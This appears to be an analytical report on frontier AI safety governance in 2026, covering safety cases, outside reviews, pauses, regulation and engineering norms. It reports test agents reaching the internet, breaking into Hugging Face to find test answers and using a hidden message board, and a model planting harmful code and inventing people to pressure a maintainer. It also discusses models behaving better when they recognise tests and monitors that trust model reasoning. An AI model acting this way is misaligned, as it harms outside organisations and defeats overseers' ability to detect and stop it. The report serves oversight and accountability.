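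Some companies explain why they leave out certain hazards. OpenAI and Meta select hazards that are, among other things, plausible, measurable and severe. Cohere excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it thought studies of those dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity". This is true of much of the research, but it makes the danger uncertain and doesn't justify treating it as zero.

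### Safety cases for AI models

In an AI safety case, the developer usually argues one or more of three things: that the model is not capable of serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, makes eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in some situations. Anthropic supports the second with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it tried to train models to behave badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave.

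Anthropic also lists ways its assessment could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave better in them. Anthropic includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is the company's own model.

The report answers part of the MIRI essay by explicitly addressing undetected misalignment. But it states its claims in phrases like "somewhat unlikely", which one reader may take to mean 10 per cent and another 40.

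In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers in industries with this tradition start a safety case when development starts and keep revising it until they decommission the system. Most writing on AI safety cases covers only whether a finished model is safe to release.

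The difference affects what counts as evidence of safety. Aerospace companies argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers removed or reduced hazards at every stage of its design and then tested the result. An AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong can make only the last part of that argument.

Under the York researchers' approach, a developer worried about biological weapons would begin before training, by considering what dangerous material to leave out of the training data. If it first considered the risk at release, it would be too late to change that data. Some dangerous material would remain because the data are too vast to clean completely, so the developer would then train the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect too, so the developer would add further safeguards. Finally, a named person would either accept the remaining risk in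 writing or pay for more protection.

Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that count only catastrophes as hazards, such as one influential proposal that set the bar at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that has learned the wrong goal may do minor harm in one setting and enormous harm in another, so an engineer would record the fault the first time it appeared, following the reasoning behind near-miss reporting.

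Their solution for extreme risks is less convincing. They point out that if a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else in a calculation. They recommend the British principle that a company must reduce a risk until the cost of further precautions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But almost no cost would be grossly disproportionate to reducing the risk of human extinction, so the principle does little to help a company decide when it has done enough.

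The paper mainly covers what researchers have written, and Anthropic's practice is somewhat better than that literature. Its August report covers how the company trained its models and how its own staff use them, including models it has not released. The larger difference from nuclear power and North Sea oil is that Google DeepMind must persuade its own governance body, whereas an oil company must persuade a regulator.

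### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has asked METR to review the arguments in its risk reports since October 2025. That month it published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for later obligations. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company gave METR unredacted drafts and other material. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version.

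In October 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Anthropic had raised its own rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that the reason was recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. This counts in Anthropic's favour. NASA's managers, by contrast, had treated each new sign of O-ring damage as consistent with their earlier confidence.

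Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

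A model's lack of ability protects people only until the company builds a more capable one, so the review offers little reassurance about the next model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders with only the public report could not have discovered this.

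Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method. The veto right still weakens the evidence a little, because readers cannot be sure they would have seen a less favorable review. The publication of METR's critical findings in May and October makes suppression less likely. Shipbuilders have no such veto over a classification society's surveyor, who can refuse a certificate without their permission.

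METR had much better access for two reports in November, but under different terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. Anthropic had said its models had not crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but the review found it plausible that they already had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely state its conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to take more of its better-informed opinion on trust.

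Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic find a security incident it had missed. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

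### A proposal for regular audits

METR's reviews depend on agreements with each company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more regular system. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models only its staff use.

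The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is about the best that exists today. Auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and look at the company more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

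Several of the recommendations address problems that also arose in older industries. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry, and answer to a body that could withdraw their accreditation. Each finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, because a later change can introduce a new fault, as a software update did with Waymo's school-bus fault.

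Some of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and might gain from more auditing. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra values outside evaluation but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make claims precise enough to check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test because it learned to pass that test in training.

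This objection applies to some parts of an audit more than others. An auditor can already check whether a company protects its models from theft or whether it followed its own procedure before a release. Checking whether the procedure measures the right thing is much harder. Evolve Bank & Trust's auditors, for instance, kept approving its accounts while its records and Synapse's disagreed.

### Who can tell a company to stop?

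In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Collman and colleagues note that the company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but dropped this promise in a later version. They found no such promise in any other framework they read.

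In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. In return, it publishes regular risk reports and has moved towards outside review of them.

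Anthropic argues that stopping alone would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation who had criticised the change. Amodei said the new policy gave Anthropic necessary flexibility. He described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He cited costly decisions, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse, as evidence of good faith.

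This argument has some merit, because a pause by one developer might only change which company builds a dangerous model first. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should try to do at least as much as it recommends for everyone.

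Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that is meant to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. This is a much weaker power than being able to stop a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separately covers how to select reviewers and what access to give them.

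Companies can still pause development voluntarily. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it had paused parts of Astra's development after its own tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the industry who had the final say on such decisions or could veto them.

### What the law now requires

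Some of these voluntary norms have become legal requirements. GovAI says that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate the framework, but each company writes its own. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to do something "as appropriate" than a promise to do it within 30 days, so the law may discourage the kind of firm commitment that Stelling and colleagues wanted to see.

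Anthropic's conduct suggests this concern is real. In December 2025 it published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the older policy more comprehensive, and Calvin complained that the new document had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended this, too, as a matter of flexibility.

The European rules are more specific about what a developer's risk-management framework must contain. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Developers that choose not to sign must still fulfil their duties under the Act.

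California does not set a maximum acceptable risk or require an outside audit, so companies there still largely decide whether to adopt those norms. The size of the fines also limits what the state can achieve, because a rich company has more to fear from losing permission to operate, as Cruise did. The European Commission gained a comparable power on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now restrict models' access to the European market, evaluate models itself, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

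## What do frontier AI companies do when safety measures cost them?

A published safety framework is easy for a company to follow until doing so would delay a model, lose money or cause embarrassment. Several such conflicts arose in 2026. During safety tests, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) broke into outsiders' computer systems. The developers had to decide what to tell the public and whether to stop work.

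### Who knew, and when they told the public

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code collections, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network.

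OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, although the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. NASA had similarly made a repair to the shuttle's O-rings and flown again before it understood the fault.

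Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July. The company linked its own agents to the attack the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. That was fast, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it. OpenAI had been less open about a breach in 2023. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, citing the New York Times, reports that executives told employees but not the public, because the attacker had not reached customers' information.

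Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. The partner that built the tests had told the models they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure. It had given agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept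 it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

| | First sign or harmful act | Discovery of the outside intrusion | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late May | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, earliest known incident | January | August | September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

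All three organisations disclosed quickly once they understood what had happened, but they were poor at noticing it. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from this incident.

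The companies may not have been legally required to publish most of this. California requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, though a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers.

### How the explanations changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and reported that Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real. Making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It also disclosed that one of its new monitoring tools would have missed the incident because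 the tool also accepted the model's reasoning.

Anthropic corrected itself in September, about two months before it sold shares to the public, when bad news could have cost it money. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its problems, but the correction still compares well with Cruise's decision not to correct a misleading press statement.

Anthropic also ran newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

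AISI was more careful from the start about what the model believed, writing in its first report that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. In September Anthropic said it planned to assess the British incident as well. In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project.

### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

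After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned such run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI can easily afford that, so the delay to its research was probably the larger sacrifice.

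OpenAI explained that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models' abilities. It had another reason to slow down, since early tests suggested its Astra model might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. The framework therefore seems to have influenced a costly decision, although OpenAI was also under pressure from public embarrassment. It has since released Astra models.

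Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks that summer. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

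Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research. In the group's model, it would then postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

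Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

These estimates leave out the delay's main purpose, better security and alignment. Six weeks that produced much better protection against theft could be worth far more than three days. But Anthropic has not yet shown what it gained, so outsiders cannot yet judge the delay.

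It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to expect a large loss. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a price rise does not make the delay insincere. If investors reward caution, other companies have a reason to copy it.

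Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had earlier held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The potential loss of business is easier to see in that case, because rivals could gain customers while Anthropic waited.

The evidence from the other companies is weaker. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. A company gives up much less by agreeing than by delaying a model. Meta did risk embarrassment when it disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

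### Missed deadlines and late documents

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, but paused some of its training that summer. OpenAI, which had made no such promise, also paused. Written commitments were therefore a poor guide to the companies' actions, but outsiders cannot enforce a voluntary pause.

Other companies failed to do things they had promised or that their rivals did routinely. xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for its final safety framework and published it in August. TechCrunch reported that the company let the deadline pass without acknowledging it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public was already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was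 not a frontier model. This distinction is reasonable if a company applies it consistently, but the company itself decides which models count as frontier models.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California's new law, by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

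None of these lapses is known to have hurt anyone, and a company that published a document late may still have run the tests. But the delay kept outsiders from looking for mistakes until people were already using the model.

### Employees who objected

OpenAI has the best-documented record of discouraging criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to disparage the company. For some, those shares were most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the provision. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. It said it had never taken anyone's shares back, but the threat alone could silence people.

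OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he had sent its board a memo arguing that its security was too weak. He said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and said he had leaked information. The public evidence does not show who was right, so his case is less clear than that of David Lochridge, whom OceanGate fired within days of his critical inspection of Titan.

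Conditions have since improved in some ways. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It is hard to imagine OceanGate's employees doing something similar. But signing a general statement with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than telling a manager that a particular model should not go ahead.

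Several senior safety staff have recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their departures alone do not show that the company ignored or punished them.

### Seeking exemptions from the law

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that would narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted some of these amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. The governor vetoed the bill.

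In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with it. OpenAI argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Fifty sets of rules could be wasteful, but Congress had passed no federal safety law for frontier models, so the proposal would have replaced enforceable rules with voluntary ones.

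Amodei now takes nearly the opposite position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued. Lifland quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block releases, and even internal training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This proposal goes well beyond what Anthropic would accept in 2024. It would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and smaller companies might find the requirements harder to meet.

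In Europe, the dispute is about whether existing law applies. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argued in October that the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents. The argument is strongest for the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to sell it.

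The exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the agents attacked real companies. But the Act's definition of such testing seems intended for deliberate trials, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test isolated. Sources who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

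If the exemption applies, the law has a large gap. Lawmakers mainly expected danger to begin when a company put a model on the market, but these models caused harm while their developers were still testing them.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it thought their voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* reported on 6 December 2026 that the Commission was still studying the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. Neither company has yet had to defend its conduct in formal proceedings under the AI Act.

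### Companies that warn about their own products

The frontier AI companies look better than OceanGate on the five questions used for the earlier cases, but they rely heavily on their own judgement.

The safeguards OpenAI declined to use in its tests were mostly its own, and it left them off partly to measure its models' full abilities. Afterwards, it offered disclosure and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to records and staff.

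The companies themselves held most of the power to stop them. Hugging Face could defend its servers but could not halt OpenAI's tests. Governments may have more power than they usually exercise. Parekh writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that invited monitors can do the same job. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

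The series of intrusions was real but caused no known injuries, so the incidents fall somewhere between accidents and near misses. Afterwards, OpenAI told staff to pause any activity that triggers its most serious alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. AISI began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. These changes address the failures well, but the companies can reverse their own rules at any time.

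The main difference from the earlier cases is that several AI founders have warned of the danger themselves. Stockton Rush, by contrast, insisted that nobody would die under his watch. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman said that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, signed the employees' statement.

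Such warnings make it harder for these companies to claim after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen it. But the warnings don't restrain the companies themselves, as Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally shows.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic's warnings about AI are sincere. In June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Karpf noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block training is better evidence of sincerity than his warnings, because officials could use that power against Anthropic.

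## Do safety-engineering norms fit frontier AI?

In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained that people worried about AI causing human extinction had rejected the safety practices of other engineering fields. He shared their worry but called the rejection "one of the dumbest mistakes" that "otherwise very smart people" had made. He wanted developers to find hazards, rank them and present the analysis so that others could follow it, and he thought "we'll get there" if they did.

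Achiam was criticising a research community, but the same complaint applies to any AI company that declines to follow an old norm. Such a company may be arrogant, or may have judged correctly that the norm does not fit its product. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Mowshowitz replies that ordinary safety practices are necessary but not sufficient, although a company that followed them might learn that it needs to stop.

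### How engineers assure an autopilot

Bloomfield and Rushby, both engineers, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their 2024 paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, reduces the assurance of flight software to eight steps.

| Step | What engineers do for an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail |
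| 2. System requirements | State what the autopilot must achieve, such as holding the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could cause harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set limits and acceptable failure rates, and insist that no single fault can cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards create |
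| 6. Specification | Describe how the autopilot will work |
| 7. Verification | Show that the design and the software meet the safety requirements |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue from the evidence that the aircraft is fit to enter service |

Developers of a general-purpose AI model do not know where their customers will use it, so they struggle with every step of safety engineering from defining the model's environment to validating it. Any system that learns from data is also hard to specify and verify, because nobody understands well enough how it works.

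Bloomfield and Rushby blame accidents in modern aircraft on validation and the steps leading up to it, and say poor verification has caused none. They cite Boeing's failure to deal with a single faulty sensor in MCAS. They found those same steps missing from AI safety frameworks in late 2024. The frameworks relied on weaker evidence such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The frameworks' main remedy was to adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

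They would add a guard, a separate and simpler device that engineers can check thoroughly. Nuclear reactor operators do not need to model every event in the core, because a guard can shut the reactor down if a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow leave a safe range. AI companies have since added more monitoring from outside the model, so this criticism is partly out of date. But the monitors are often AI models too, which nobody can check as thoroughly as a pressure gauge.

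### Old disasters and new technology

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI is not exceptional. (AUC measures how accurately a model classifies things.) In their view, the people involved in most great industrial disasters knew about the hazard beforehand, but their organisations failed to act. They list six lessons that the AI industry has not learned: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave users or operators to take the blame.

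Silicon Valley Bank is cited as an example of an organization discouraging bad news. A test by its risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.

Kroll and colleagues also note that technology companies already practise some of this discipline when they keep websites running. Under site reliability engineering, a company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. If a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company postpones new features until the service is more stable. This is good evidence that fast-moving software companies can hold themselves to a limit. But an outage costs the company money directly, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model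 would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulators may have to impose limits where a company's own interests don't lead it to set them.

They reject the idea of AI as "a disaster in itself", along with risks from "hypothetical future inventions". They think such talk distracts people from present harms and from how particular systems fail. For instance, one American health-care model used past spending to predict how ill patients were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less had been spent on their care.

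The example shows a real and neglected harm, but it is a poor reason to exclude future ones. Every hazard is hypothetical before somebody uses the machine. Nobody had unlocked SpaceShipTwo's feather too early until the flight that killed Michael Alsbury, and investigators still faulted the builder for not considering that mistake. Kroll and colleagues favour Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which lets analysts choose which losses to prevent, and they could choose human extinction as easily as biased health care.

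### Byrnes's reply to Achiam

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for NASA's Parker Solar Probe. His reply to Achiam, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), begins by describing what those colleagues did.

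They knew exactly what the device had to do and what conditions it would face. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including the ways each part could fail. They compared detailed test measurements with these predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something nobody had thought of. They then inspected every stage of construction and investigated faults and near misses.

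Byrnes doubts that anyone could do this for AGI. He imagines asking an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did and build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it would do things nobody had yet thought of, which would also make it impossible to specify.

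Achiam suggested in 2022 that developers write hundreds of pages on acceptable behaviour in each area of use. Byrnes argues that such a document wouldn't solve the problem, even if it only listed what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He says that a capable AI held to the letter of the list would find loopholes, and that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough.

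This reply is persuasive if the AI is looking for loopholes, but less so if it is merely unsure what people want. Someone who sincerely wants to follow the spirit of medical ethics still benefits from a long code of practice, because they can mean well and still not know what to do in some hard cases.

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes replies that no safe test resembles a world in which millions of AIs work together, invent technologies and could seize power. He compares the trial-and-error approach to testing a small nuclear weapon to find out whether a large one might ignite the atmosphere. The small explosion would not show that the large one was safe.

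Byrnes still thinks AI developers need high-reliability engineering. The Parker Solar Probe's sensor had to work the first time it reached the sun, and he thinks AGI will have to work the first time it can act beyond human control. He calls the old practices the "bare minimum", but admits that he does not know how to apply them to AGI. Perhaps engineers would have to specify an AI's motives instead of its actions. He therefore treats the poor fit as a reason for alarm, and directs Achiam's complaint back at OpenAI and its rivals. He thinks these companies lack the culture and the time for such work, and mostly do not want to do it.

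A capable model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a steel strut is no stronger on a test rig than in a rocket. If testers see no misbehaviour in 300 trials, the 3/*n* rule lets them rule out a misbehaviour rate above 1 per cent. But if the model recognises 90 per cent of the trials as tests and behaves well in those, only 30 trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to 10 per cent. The testers cannot correct for this unless they know how often the model recognised a test.

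### A hazard analysis for a coding agent

Byrnes is writing about machines more general than today's. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried established safety-engineering methods on something AI companies already have, an agent that writes and runs code inside the company. They imagined a company based on public documents from real ones, and assumed that it already monitored its agents and had people review the agents' code.

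One of their methods was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's view that accidents arise from how parts interact. Most of the analysis went smoothly.

| Step | One result for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Name the losses to prevent | People lose control of the company's code or computer systems |
| Find the hazards that could lead to them | The safeguards are too weak for the model in use |
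| Turn each hazard into a requirement | Safeguards must match the model's abilities. If they fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model |
| Draw who controls what | A safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code |
| Ask how each command could be unsafe | The safety team shuts the agent down too late |
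| Explain how that could happen | The alarm arrives late, or staff need too long to approve the shutdown |

This accident can happen even if the monitor and the staff do exactly what the company expects. The public documents describe monitoring with a 30-minute delay. If staff need another 15 minutes to decide and the agent makes one change a minute, it will make 45 more changes before anyone stops it. The company could prevent this by holding back each change until the monitor has checked it, but its engineers would then work more slowly.

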